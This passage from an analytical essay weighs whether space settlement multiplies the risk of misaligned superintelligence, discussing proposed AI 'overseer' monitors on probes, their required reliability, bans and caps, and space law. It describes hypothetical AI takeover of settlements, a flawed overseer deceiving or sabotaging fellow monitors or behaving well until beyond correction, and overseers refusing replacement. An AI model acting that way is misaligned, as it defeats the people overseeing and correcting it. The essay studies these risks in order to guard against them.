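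A single value of *s* also leaves out time. An AI that fails to take a settlement can try again, or use worlds it has taken as bases for the next attack. If its chance of success is 1% per century, it has a 63% chance of succeeding within 10,000 years. The defenders could use the same centuries to build better sensors and spread out. If the chance began at 10% per century and they halved it every hundred years, the AI would have about a 19% chance of ever succeeding.

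## Shared rules and AI overseers

The argument that each settlement adds danger assumes that nobody can stop a settlement from building a misaligned superintelligence. On one planet, a government could try to prevent this with laws, inspectors and police. Enforcement between worlds is much harder, because neither news nor police can travel faster than light.

A radio message takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. It would take more than four years to reach the nearest star and up to about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. If a settlement *d* light years from Earth loses control of its AI, the news reaches Earth *d* years later, and ships travelling from Earth at a fraction *v* of the speed of light arrive *d*/*v* years after that. With ships at 10% of the speed of light, help reaches the nearest star 46 years after the accident and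 a settlement fifty light years away after 550 years. An AI that doubled its industry every year would grow it about 70 trillion times larger in 46 years, if it didn't run out of materials first.

The threat of punishment wouldn't help much either. It deters people from breaking rules on purpose, but a settlement that loses control of its AI does so by mistake. Its people are the first victims, so they already have strong reason to be careful, and a later penalty could add little to it. An authority that wanted to prevent such accidents would have to be present in the settlement before they happened.

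### Whether anyone could keep order

Some writers on space settlement think that no authority could do this. Émile Torres, then writing as Phil Torres, argued in the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) that people on different worlds would develop their own cultures and alter their own bodies and brains until they could hardly understand one another's motives. Neighbours who don't trust each other arm themselves in self-defence, and each then takes the other's weapons as a sign of a coming attack. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to a war that neither side wanted.

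The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people escape this trap by submitting to a "Leviathan", a ruler strong enough to keep the peace. Torres doubts that a Leviathan could work in space because its enforcers would arrive too late, like police who turn up three weeks after a robbery. A ship that left Earth in 2018 at a quarter of the speed of light would reach the reported planet Gliese 581 d in 2098, and Earth would hear of its safe arrival in 2118. Torres doesn't expect threats of retaliation to keep the peace either, because with billions of civilisations, the victim of an attack might not know who was responsible.

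Daniel Deudney makes a similar case in his book *Dark Skies*. According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, he expects settlements to live in anarchy, meaning that no higher authority can reliably settle disputes and enforce the result. He also expects them to find it easier to damage one another than to defend themselves, and he draws on Scott Sagan's research on nuclear weapons accidents. But Deudney is also wary of strong central power. Cabrera, who interviewed him for the World Government Research Network, describes his earlier book *Bounding Power* as an attempt to remedy the dangers of both anarchy and a very powerful global government.

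In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Torres treats very different distances alike. He considers delays of minutes or hours within the solar system trivial, and delays of years or decades between neighbouring stars comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer. He thinks the problems Torres describes begin only with delays of thousands of years.

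Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Light takes about four hours to get from the Sun to Neptune, so all the planets are well within that range. A signal to the nearest star would take about 17 times as long as the voyage to Australia. Nobody knows how quickly a government loses control as delays grow beyond three months, but Ćirković seems to be right about Mars and too optimistic about the stars.

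Ćirković also argues that war between stars would rarely make sense, because defenders would have an overwhelming advantage, undefended stars would be plentiful, and our distant descendants would probably have lost the aggression that humans inherited from evolution. This is a reasonable answer to Torres, who mainly worries about wars between peoples, but a weaker one to the argument from AI. Ćirković makes an exception for a huge gap in technology, which he considers very unlikely between two human groups. A misaligned superintelligence would have that kind of lead over a settlement with no such AI. It could also attack without any inherited aggression, simply because it had a use for the settlement's materials.

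He expects dangerous ideas to spread between worlds through radio messages or self-reproducing software rather than invading fleets. He also expects resistance to them to improve, as it has with computer viruses, but antivirus developers have never faced a virus more intelligent than they are.

### A common constitution

If communication delays within the solar system are trivial, something like ordinary government might work there. In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford replies to Deudney with a plan that starts with a stronger United Nations or a new World Space Agency and leads eventually to an interplanetary federation. Earth and Mars would each keep their own government but hand certain matters to a common one. Those matters could include the most dangerous AI projects. Federal inspectors on Mars could consult Earth within the hour, but they would still need the power to shut down a data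 centre without waiting for permission, because a fast AI could do a lot of damage in twenty minutes.

Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, is less hopeful. He thinks there has been almost no progress on governing space in recent decades, and he isn't sure that useful rules will arrive in time.

Ord has long thought that humanity would want to bind all its settlements to a common constitution. He says so in the comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that contains his model of backups. The constitution would forbid settlements from attacking one another, preparing advanced weapons to do so, or improperly seizing new territory. It could also include a rule about superintelligence.

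A constitution would reduce the danger without removing it, because people who obey every rule still have accidents. With 1,000 settlements and *m* at 1%, at least one misaligned superintelligence is practically certain. If the constitution reduced *m* to 0.1% everywhere, the chance of at least one would still be 63%. If one settlement in twenty ignored the constitution and stayed at 1%, the chance would be 77%. A rule that people merely agree to can't protect a thousand settlements unless it makes accidents extremely rare.

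### What enforcement would have to achieve

Stone set out his requirements for a governing system in 2025, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. He wants a system that can:

1. spread ahead of the settlers, or at least with them;
2. resist every attempt to overthrow, manipulate or avoid it;
3. know every possible route to a disaster that could destroy a galactic civilisation, or to suffering on an astronomical scale;
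4. observe anything people do that might lead there;
5. stop them;
6. identify emerging alien civilisations and either bring them into the system or work with them.

Stone says the third, fourth and fifth requirements more or less describe God. He concludes that people may need to build a superintelligence before settling other stars.

It is very hard to know every route to disaster when the dangers depend on undiscovered physics. It's easier for AI, since people already know that a superintelligence needs computers and the energy to run them. The fewer computers it needs, the harder it would be to watch for one. A few inspectors could find a data centre the size of a town by its power lines and waste heat, but if a superintelligence could run on a household computer, somebody would have to watch every household.

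Stone's argument depends on settlements being powerful, divergent and numerous, so by 2026 he was considering less godlike arrangements that would reduce at least one of these features. One option is to limit how much each settlement can own, which would reduce its power, but someone would still have to enforce the limit.

Stone first imagines a single enforcer with far more resources than anyone else. It could defeat any settlement that broke the rules, but it would have to spread its forces widely enough to respond quickly while keeping them concentrated enough to win. It might also become corrupt, change its values over time, or cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Alternatively, settlements could agree to act together against any rule-breaker, with nobody in charge. But a few settlements that thought the rules were stupid could combine their resources and break them, and he expects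 this to happen often among billions of settlements.

Stone also quotes Jacob Watts's suggestion to build monitoring into every settlement's infrastructure. The monitor would instantly delete anything irrelevant and would have little power beyond alerting people to a dangerous project. Stone thinks this sounds practical because the alert could come long before anyone started building.

An alarm alone wouldn't save a settlement whose neighbours are decades away, but it would give those neighbours time to prepare before any probe arrived. In the earlier formulas, alarms lower *s*, the chance that a misaligned AI takes a given other settlement. They lower *m* only if someone close by can respond.

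To make settlements diverge less, Stone suggests sending the same AI system to each star and updating it from a central location when people discover new dangers or change their moral views. Anyone who captured that location could then send instructions to every settlement.

### An overseer on every probe

An AI overseer would both raise the alarm and enforce the rules locally. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, suggested this in response to Stone's 2025 essay. He disagreed that interstellar travel would probably doom the future, because he expected that people would probably find a way to enforce laws, such as sending AI monitors with settlers to stop them from doing dangerous things.

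Forethought developed the idea in an August 2026 essay, which calls the overseer a "nightwatchman", after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends people from attack. Forethought credits Avi Parrack and others with earlier versions. It also found a passing mention of the idea in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a plan from the nonprofit AI Futures Project. The plan mainly proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

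In Forethought's proposal, people would first agree on a short code requiring everyone to respect one another's property and forbidding them to destroy the universe or create astronomical amounts of suffering. Every probe leaving the solar system would then carry a superintelligent overseer with this code. The overseer would have to remain stronger than anything else in the new settlement, so it would monitor industrial growth and audit the use of computing power. If the settlers built another superintelligence, the overseer would make sure that the new one was either aligned with it or unable to interfere.

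The overseer would also stop any probe from leaving the settlement without a copy of the overseer on board. Every later settlement would therefore have one too, even if Earth never learned that the settlement existed. This would meet Stone's requirement that the system spread along with the settlers.

Forethought worries mainly about people who waste resources in a race to claim stars, cause enormous suffering or trigger vacuum decay. It doesn't discuss a misaligned AI that escapes from one settlement and conquers others, but the check on new superintelligences would cover that case. The check lowers *m*, so it would help even if space favours the attacker.

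Forethought would let probes travel without an overseer if they are very slow or carry no self-replicating technology, though nobody yet knows exactly which probes would be dangerous. It warns against sending overseers later, because a settlement that had gone wrong might outrun or overpower them.

Stone's worry about a mission that sets out too early also applies to AI overseers. He told a reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that people with superintelligence could almost certainly catch up with such a mission, but that the settlers might not want an AI to govern them.

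### How many failures overseers would have to stop

Suppose overseers stop a share *c* of the failures that would otherwise produce a misaligned superintelligence. Each settlement's remaining risk is *m*(1 − *c*). If any AI that gets past its overseer destroys everyone, the total risk for *n* settlements is

1 − (1 − *m*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

The table gives the total risk for 1,000 settlements with *m* at 1%.

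| Failures that overseers stop | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | more than 99.99% |
| 50% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 63% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

With a thousand settlements, overseers that stop nine out of ten failures still leave humanity more likely to die than to survive. To keep the total risk below 10%, they have to stop about 99% of failures.

Overseers must be more reliable as the number of settlements grows. A hundred settlements need overseers that stop about 90% of failures, and a million need overseers that stop 99.999%. With 100 billion settlements, overseers could miss only about one failure in ten billion. The required reliability also rises over time if people keep building new kinds of AI. If 1,000 settlements each faced a new 1% risk every century, overseers would have to stop 99.99% of failures to keep the total risk below 10% over 10,000 years.

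Forethought wants a stricter standard, in which the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future is far below one. In the example of 1,000 settlements and 99% success, the expected number is 0.1. Forethought admits that nobody can build anything so reliable today, but thinks backups, error correction and software with mathematically proven properties might make that reliability possible.

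### Keeping the rules for millions of years

Human institutions rarely keep the same purpose for even a few centuries, because their founders die and their successors reinterpret the rules or stop caring about them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly far into the future. They think AGI would also make it feasible to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

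Part of the reason is that computers can correct copying errors. Suppose an overseer's rules take up a billion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping each year. An overseer that keeps three copies can compare them once a year and restore each bit to the majority value. An error survives only if the same bit flips in at least two copies in the same year, and the chance of this happening anywhere in the rules is about 0.3% per year. With seven copies, the same bit would have to flip in at least four, and the chance of this happening even once in a billion years is about 1 in 28,000.

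This assumes that the copies fail independently, so the overseer would have to store them far apart. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt it. An overseer stronger than everyone around it would be well placed to stop others from interrupting it.

The same stability would help if settlers' values drifted and some rejected their original AI. Overseers could refuse to be replaced and could check any new AI the settlers built.

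But perfect copying preserves mistakes as well as good rules, and it doesn't settle what the rules mean. The space supplement to *AI 2040* says that torture and slavery are hard to define, and that superintelligent AI might have to help work out the exact limits. "Misaligned" may be just as hard to define. If the overseers weren't identical, two of them with the same text could reach different verdicts on the same new AI and not learn of the disagreement for decades.

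### When the overseer is the problem

An overseer is itself a superintelligence with the power to defeat everyone in its settlement, so a misaligned one would be a disaster. If all the overseers are copies of one design, a serious flaw would affect them all. Call the chance of such a flaw *f*. The total risk becomes

1 − (1 − *f*) × (1 − *m*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

With 1,000 settlements and overseers that stop 99% of failures, a 5% chance of a fatal shared flaw raises the total risk of losing everyone from 9.5% to 14%. That 5% chance stays the same however many settlements there are.

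Overseers therefore suit large civilisations better than small ones. If *m* is 1%, Earth and Mars together face a 2% risk without overseers and more than 5% with them. Overseers lower the total risk only when there are at least six settlements.

An overseer might not add all of *f* as new risk. If Earth has already been through its AI transition, people there may have trusted an aligned superintelligence with enormous power for years. An overseer based on that AI would add much less risk. It would still add some, because it would have to work for far longer and in conditions that Earth's AI had never encountered.

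In a comment that Forethought quotes, Parrack suggests that the overseer could be a combination of narrow enforcement programs and intelligent systems that people could prove safe, rather than a single mind with broad abilities. Forethought thinks it will probably be possible one day to build secure AI with a precisely limited job, but it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees of this kind.

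People could also look for flaws in overseers within the solar system, where help is only minutes or months away. One reader of the Forethought essay proposed increasing everyone's resources there tenfold at a time and seeing what goes wrong at each step. But this wouldn't catch an overseer that behaved well until it was too far away for anyone to correct.

Another possible remedy is to give settlements overseers that differ in design but enforce the same code. Forethought points out that this makes it less likely that they all fail together but more likely that at least one fails. If each design has an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of ten designs is flawed is about 40%. If one failed overseer is enough to doom every settlement, that's much worse than the 5% risk from a single shared design.

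Forethought doesn't discuss putting several designs in the same settlement, which might avoid this trade-off. Suppose every settlement has the same three overseers, each of a different design, and they can act only when two of them agree. If each design has an independent 5% chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that two or more are flawed is 0.7%. But an overseer that notices a dangerous AI can't stop it alone, so each has to catch about 94% of failures for the group to catch 99%.

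The 0.7% figure is probably too low, because people who design three overseers from the same research are likely to make some of the same mistakes. A misaligned overseer might also be able to deceive or sabotage the other two.

### The danger of permanent tyranny

Overseers that worked perfectly could still be terrible if they enforced bad rules. Ćirković argues that the greatest evils in history came from attempts to force people to be alike, not from their diversity. He adds that if diversity among the stars were dangerous enough to justify a Leviathan, the same reasoning would justify one on Earth, where enemies are much easier to reach. He considers the loss of personal freedoms comparable to death, or even worse. He was answering Torres, some years before Forethought's essay appeared, but he has similar doubts about what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-maker at the highest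 level. He writes that perhaps every realistic singleton would be morally repugnant.

Because a permanent dystopia counts as an existential catastrophe, *f* should include the chance of tyranny. If there is a 2% chance that the overseers are misaligned and a 20% chance that they faithfully enforce dreadful rules forever, *f* is about 22%. With *m* at 1% and overseers that stop 99% of failures, the total risk for 1,000 settlements is 29%, compared with near-certain destruction without overseers. For ten settlements, overseers would raise the risk from 10% to 22%. They reduce the total risk only if there are at least 25 settlements. Someone who agrees with Ćirković might regard constant surveillance as a catastrophe in itself, in which case no number of settlements would justify overseers.

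Forethought accepts that the surveillance would have to be extensive. Overseers would need to detect superweapons, unauthorised spacecraft and attempts to disable the overseers themselves, which might mean monitoring every large industrial site. Forethought doesn't think any present government should have such power, because a government can use tools for catching terrorists against its critics.

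Forethought hopes to limit the harm by keeping the shared code narrow and letting settlements govern themselves in every other respect. Overseers could strictly enforce rules against causing vacuum decay while being lenient about unpaid taxes. They might switch themselves off once people have settled every star they can reach and the expansion of the universe has carried the galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Forethought thinks most of the people who ever live might live after that.

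Parrack would also separate power from privilege. The overseers, which he calls "servant angels", would have the power to use force but few privileges, while citizens would have great freedom and wealth but could not coerce one another.

Even a short code can favour some people over others. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that under the plan's space rules, the distribution of wealth before AGI would carry over into permanent property rights in space. An overseer that protected those rights would also protect the inequality. But a code meant only to prevent misaligned AI wouldn't need a rule about who owns which star, so it could be shorter than Forethought's and leave ownership to the settlements.

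Someone also has to be able to correct the code. Forethought warns that rules that are too hard to change could end moral progress, and that dangerous people could rewrite them if changing them were too easy. A settlement that could switch off its own overseer could also build whatever AI it liked. Forethought would therefore let legitimate authorities update all the overseers, perhaps after a vote of everyone.

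If the furthest settlements were 100 light years from Earth, such a vote would take three centuries: one for the proposal to reach them, one for their votes to come back, and one for the result to go out. Forethought expects that few updates will be needed to deal with new dangers, because scientists will probably have discovered most of them before anyone leaves the solar system. But a rule could also turn out to be cruel. The people living under it could wait three hundred years for permission to change it, and the other settlements might vote against them.

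## Delaying, capping or restricting settlement

AI overseers would let people settle wherever they like and try to make every settlement safe. The alternative is to have fewer dangerous settlements. People could wait before founding new settlements, limit their number or size, or found only the kinds that can't build a superintelligence.

### Waiting before leaving

In 2025 Stone proposed banning interstellar travel until people understand the dangers that could destroy a galactic civilisation and know how to govern one. There may be plenty of time to arrange this, as a forecast he cited from the prediction site Metaculus gave a median date of 2248 for the first interstellar mission and a one-in-four chance that it leaves by 2116. He wants the ban in place before the first mission because a single success could start an expansion that nobody can call back. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*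 raises a similar concern about groups that rush to settle independently. Once they have left, it could be far harder for all of humanity to agree on anything, such as a ban on a powerful weapon.

A delay keeps the number of settlements low while people work on the premises of the argument from AI, but it doesn't remove any of those premises by itself. If Earth gets through its AI transition during the delay, settlers can take aligned AI with them and may not need a transition of their own. If people agree on common rules, they can build enforcement into every settlement from the start. If neither happens, settlement will be as dangerous after the delay as before it.

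Stone's ban on interstellar travel also misses the settlements that matter most for AI. It doesn't cover Mars, and a misaligned AI would probably find it much easier to reach Earth from there than from another star. Stone has separately suggested that a self-sustaining Martian civilisation could be the point of no return. A delay meant to deal with AI would have to cover the solar system, but it could end when Earth's AI transition does. If a settlement needs a century to become capable of building its own AI, such a delay might have almost no downside. That could still be true if AI were postponed as well. In *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments push superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040, and ten years wouldn't be long enough for a Martian city to develop that capability.

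Other proposals would delay settlement longer. Forethought's essay on AI overseers suggests holding probes back until people have decided on the overseers' design and rules, and perhaps until technology is close to its limits, when the remaining dangers should be clearer. *The most important thing we'll ever do* proposes that superintelligent AI philosophers first spend a long time studying ethics, arguing that whoever reaches space first will probably make serious moral mistakes. But people could trust those philosophers only if Earth's AI transition had already gone well. Most of the danger from AI would then be over, apart from the chance that settlers later build a new misaligned AI.

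### What waiting costs

The universe is expanding, so every year some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. By waiting 1,000 years, humanity would lose about 0.00002% of what it could ever reach, and losing 1% would take 50 million years. If nothing else were at stake, that 1,000-year delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the chance of losing everything by only one in a million.

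The larger drawback is that humanity has no backups while it waits. The table shows the chance that a single planet survives the delay for different values of *p*, where *p* is the planet's chance of a local failure per century.

| Length of delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Survival if *p* is 10% | Survival if *p* is 1% | Survival if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
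| 1,000 years | 0.00002% | 35% | 90% | 99% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 1 in 38,000 | 37% | 90% |

Suppose that settling immediately carries a 20% risk of losing everyone, that waiting would eliminate this risk, and that settlements would then protect humanity from local failures. With *p* at 10%, waiting two centuries would be safer than settling immediately, but waiting three would not. With *p* at 0.1%, waiting would be safer for up to 22,000 years.

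A long delay therefore makes much more sense after a successful AI transition than before one, because aligned superintelligence would presumably make local failures rarer. The worst combination is to halt AI and ban settlement while the world stays as dangerous as it was. At a 10% risk per century, that world has a 65% chance of destroying itself within a thousand years, even with no settlement on Mars.

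Earth could still have backups under a ban on interstellar travel. With *p* at 10%, two independent settlements elsewhere in the solar system would raise the chance of surviving a thousand-year wait from 35% to 99%. But this works only if the two settlements don't add a large risk from AI, despite being close neighbours.

### Limits on number and size

A permanent cap on the number of settlements also leaves every premise in place, but it stops the risk from growing. In Ord's model of backups, a handful of worlds at most is best for anyone who only wants humanity to survive, so that person would give up little under a cap, while someone who hopes to fill the galaxy would give up nearly everything. JordanStone says that staying in the solar system, or in just a few star systems, is "not a serious option" for this reason.

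It might be better to cap the number of governments rather than settlements. If the danger grows with the number of independent decisions about AI, people living on fifty worlds under two or three governments would run about the same risk as people on two or three worlds. This could work between planets, where regulators can answer a message the same day. It would fail between stars, because a distant settlement would in practice govern itself, whatever its constitution required. A cap would also mean denying independence to millions of people on Mars, and such refusals have seldom gone well on Earth.

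Some writers would release space gradually. According to *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, *AI 2040* raises the idea of distributing 10% of the resources in space now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. *Contra* would instead allocate everything within 1,000 light years first and leave each further shell to a later competition or civic process, so that people can correct mistakes between rounds. Both schemes are about fairness and would do little to reduce the risk from misaligned AI. There are roughly ten million stars within 1,000 light years. If one in a thousand got a settlement with its own AI transition and *m* were only 0.1%, at least one misaligned superintelligence would be almost certain before the second round.

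Stone considers capping ownership just below the smallest amount of resources that could cause a galaxy-wide disaster, whether that is one star or a million. This removes the premise that others can't stop a dangerous settlement, because only the enforcer could legally own more. The enforcer could put its vast resources to good use until it needed them for enforcement.

Settlements might pool their resources innocently, because two cultures wanted to merge. Stone thinks the enforcer would have to oversee communications and draw borders to prevent this, and he worries that such an enforcer is "in deep tension with free will". The settlements would have a selfish reason to enforce the ceiling themselves, since none would want a neighbour to become dominant. But in a civilisation of a billion settlements with one star each, a league of 1% of them would control ten million stars.

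A worse problem is that the ceiling probably wouldn't prevent superintelligence. Stone proposes the ceiling for dangers that need enormous energy, such as vacuum decay, and assumes that easier disasters don't pose a threat. But AI companies are trying to build superintelligence with a small part of Earth's electricity, so a settlement limited to one star could build as many superintelligences as it liked.

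A superintelligence with few resources might still be dangerous. In a discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, one reader says they would fear a superintelligence on Earth even if they controlled a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors around a star, with the help of human-level AI. The same reader doubts that anyone could build such a swarm in secret, because most of the technology doesn't exist yet and the few people working on it are scattered and short of money. So a cap on resources might be fairly easy to monitor, at least at first, but still fail to limit the danger from a superintelligence.

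### Settlements that can't start the disaster

In his 2025 reply to Stone, Ord suggested making sure that almost no settlement is capable of destroying the rest. A settlement could have no people and serve some other purpose, such as harvesting energy for a later project. It could be a relatively low-technology utopia. Or its people could live in virtual worlds that machines maintain, with no way of affecting anything outside. (He also suggested identifying every such danger in advance and putting layers of safeguards around it, which is roughly the job of AI overseers.)

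In Ord's model of backups, every settlement is also a possible source of disaster, but these ones wouldn't be. Suppose that there are *b* places where people could survive, but only *r* of them could start a spreading failure. The risk per century is then roughly

*p*ᵇ + *rq*.

The next table compares the safest number of ordinary settlements against Earth plus five settlements that can't start a spreading failure. *p* is 10% everywhere.

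| *q* per century | Lowest risk with ordinary settlements | Risk with Earth and five restricted settlements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 7 in a million (six settlements) | 2 in a million |
| 0.1% | 0.4% (three settlements) | 0.1% |
| 1% | 3% (two settlements) | 1% |
| 10% | 19% (Earth alone) | 10% |

The restricted settlements protect against nearly all local failures, leaving only the danger that comes from Earth. They don't have to be very sturdy to do this. If each of the five had a 50% chance of collapsing per century, the chance that they and Earth all failed independently would still be 0.3%.

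How well this works depends on the kind of settlement. Outposts without people add no government that could decide to build a dangerous AI, but they also add no backup population unless their machines could somehow bring people back. Running a star system without people for centuries probably requires very capable AI. If that AI is a copy of Earth's, the outposts don't go through separate transitions to advanced AI, but any hidden flaw could appear in more places. A misaligned AI from elsewhere would also find a lot of industry there and no people.

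Low-technology settlements can be real backups because people live in them, and with them, it no longer holds that every settlement goes through an AI transition. Their inhabitants give up much of what technology could do for them, including modern medicine if the limit is strict. The limit can't be very strict on a world without breathable air. These settlements also make it less plausible that survivors resettle lost worlds. People without rockets can't return to Earth, and if they develop rockets, they may develop computers too.

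They would also have to keep the restriction for a very long time. If ten settlements each had a 2% chance per century of dropping it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did so within a thousand years.

People in virtual worlds could have almost any technology they wanted, as long as it stayed inside. This restriction is meant to keep a misaligned AI in one settlement from reaching the others. But an AI built inside a virtual world would still run on a physical computer, and it might find a flaw in the software or persuade someone outside to help it. The machines that keep the worlds running would also be capable AI systems. Stone thinks a future of virtual worlds could be close to ideal, partly because digital minds would use less energy than bodies. He acknowledges that some people, such as the philosopher David Pearce, think digital minds can't be conscious, and if they are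 right, a galaxy of virtual worlds would have no conscious inhabitants.

A ban on developing advanced AI anywhere except Earth would restrict settlers much less. They could keep their rockets, hospitals and physical bodies, and use AI from Earth once people there had shown it was safe. The ban is aimed directly at the premise that each settlement would make its own transition to advanced AI. Garrett suggests the opposite, that people should test AI at remote outposts.

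Settlers would lose control over a technology that might run most of their economy. They would have to trust AI that another world had designed, and if it turned out to be misaligned, every settlement would already have a copy. They could refuse to use any advanced AI, but then they would be poorly equipped to defend themselves if Earth's AI went wrong. Martians might reasonably ask why only Earth should be allowed to endanger other worlds. They might not be satisfied by the usual answer, that Earth is going to build superintelligence anyway.

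The ban would be easy to enforce early on, because until a settlement could make its own advanced chips, Earth could limit the settlement's AI by limiting chip shipments. After that, enforcement would require inspectors on Mars and probably overseers around other stars.

### What space law requires now

The main law on the subject is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than a hundred countries have joined. States are internationally responsible under the treaty for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, which they must authorise and continually supervise. A state that registers a spacecraft keeps jurisdiction and control over the craft and its personnel, even on another world. No state may claim sovereignty over the Moon, Mars or any other celestial body.

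Under these rules, if an American company founded a town on Mars, the US government would be responsible for the town's AI laboratory and would have to supervise it. The town wouldn't add another independent government that could permit a dangerous AI. On paper, this contradicts the premise that no authority prevents anyone from building one.

In practice the Outer Space Treaty removes very little of this risk. It has no rules about AI, so each state can supervise its own settlement as loosely as it supervises laboratories at home. It doesn't say who would govern people born on Mars or a city that declares independence. States can also leave the treaty with a year's notice. The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a report on regulating AI in space, starts from this treaty and from the liability rules, under which states can owe compensation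 for damage that their space objects cause. Liability gives states a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but no added reason to prevent a failure that spreads to everyone, because nobody would be left to claim compensation.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* points to further gaps. The treaty's phrase "the Moon and other celestial bodies" seems to treat everything beyond the Moon as secondary, and it's unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. A 2015 US law lets American citizens and companies own and sell what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026), in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, are more worried about the militarisation of space, which would also make it harder for rival settlements to agree on limits for AI.

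### Temporary limits

Since nobody knows what the right permanent rules would be, Forethought suggests temporary ones. Countries could ban certain uses of space resources, require international approval for them, or agree on informal norms. For example, a rule could bar any country or company from harnessing most of the Sun's output, or claiming most of the accessible stars and galaxies, this century. New space laws could also include a clause, an idea Forethought credits to Ord, that allows travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for missions that inspectors have confirmed are scientific. Forethought thinks such a clause could pass without much resistance, presumably because hardly anyone expects to need it soon.

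A law could also expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless legislators renewed it. Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years because he believed that the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a more recent precedent. It began under interim agreements, and members started negotiating permanent ones after five years. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the US to join. Forethought admits that renewals could waste a lot of effort, as everyone manoeuvres for influence before the deadline.

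A fixed expiry date is risky because the ban could end before advanced AI arrives. A 20-year ban that began in 2027 would end three years before the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AI that outdoes most professionals. Forethought also mentions laws that expire after a set amount of computation. Such a law would run out fastest during an intelligence explosion, when AI is rapidly improving AI and the law is most needed.

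Limits that depend on events avoid this problem. Forethought gives the example of a rule that takes effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. The economic trigger would come too late for a single settlement. A Martian city of a million people with average incomes would produce only about 0.01% of what Earth does, but it could still have an AI laboratory. It would be better to tie the limit to a settlement's capabilities, for example by applying it as soon as the settlement can make its own advanced chips.

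Governments may have little time to agree on any of these rules. Forethought expects perhaps a few years between when people realise that widespread settlement is coming and when it happens. The relevant officials don't take the question seriously today, presumably because they think very rapid expansion is almost impossible within the next 10 to 30 years.

### Whether a ban would hold

A ban on leaving is itself a weakest-link good, because it fails if even one group leaves. If a hundred groups could each launch a mission, and each had an independent 1% chance per century of ignoring the ban, the chance that at least one would leave in the first century would be 63%.

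One departure wouldn't necessarily defeat a ban. Suppose each interstellar settlement has a 10% chance of producing a misaligned superintelligence, which then has a 5% chance of taking over Earth. A single illegal settlement would add half a percentage point to Earth's risk, whereas a hundred legal ones would together create a 39% risk. A ban that stopped 99 missions out of 100 would therefore prevent most of the risk, but it would fail if the one settlement that slipped through founded others. If their number doubled every thousand years, there would be more than a million after 20,000 years.

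Stone thinks slow early settlers probably wouldn't be in a hurry to move on, so a faster mission could catch up with them and invite them to accept common rules. But if the settlers flew to a star fifty light years away at 90% of the speed of light and the pursuers flew at 99%, the pursuers would have to leave within five years to arrive as soon as the settlers did. A ban on interstellar travel would therefore become harder to enforce as interstellar travel became easier.

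The settlers might also decline the invitation. Whether Earth could then force them depends on how easy it is to conquer a star system. If it's easy, Earth can enforce its rules, but a misaligned AI can also spread. If it's hard, a misaligned AI will probably stay where it is, so a ban is less necessary as well as harder to enforce. A ban could exempt the harmless probes that Forethought would let travel without an overseer and cover only the few missions that pose a threat.

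Limits on human settlement wouldn't bind alien civilisations, if there are any, and Stone finds this one of the most uncomfortable parts of his own argument. A cautious humanity that stayed small might have no say in how these dangers are handled across the galaxy, so the existence of aliens could be a reason to expand quickly. But human settlements would still add to any risk from aliens. If aliens posed a 1% risk per century and unrestricted human settlement another 1%, limits that removed the human share would halve the total, as long as humanity kept enough resources to defend itself. Astronomers have found no sign of aliens so far, so people could adopt the limits now and agree to reconsider them if that changes.

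## What the argument does to the hope that existential risk will fall

People who work on existential risk often argue that reducing it deserves far more effort than other good causes, because a civilisation that survives this century could last for millions of years. But it can last that long only if the risk falls. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall and stay low. The idea goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan, who thought that every civilisation that survives this period has to take up spaceflight to stay alive. If each new settlement adds a chance of destroying all of them, spreading into space could keep the risk high. Work on existential risk today would then protect a much shorter future.

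### What lowering this century's risk is worth

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) examined how much depends on this hypothesis. He used the simple model described earlier, which he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It has a constant value *v* and risk *r* per century, and every existential catastrophe counts as an extinction. Thorstad asks what it would be worth to cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* while leaving later risks unchanged. He developed the argument in *High risk, low reward*.

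The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by *fr*. Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for all the later ones, which comes to *v*/*r*. So the cut is worth

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

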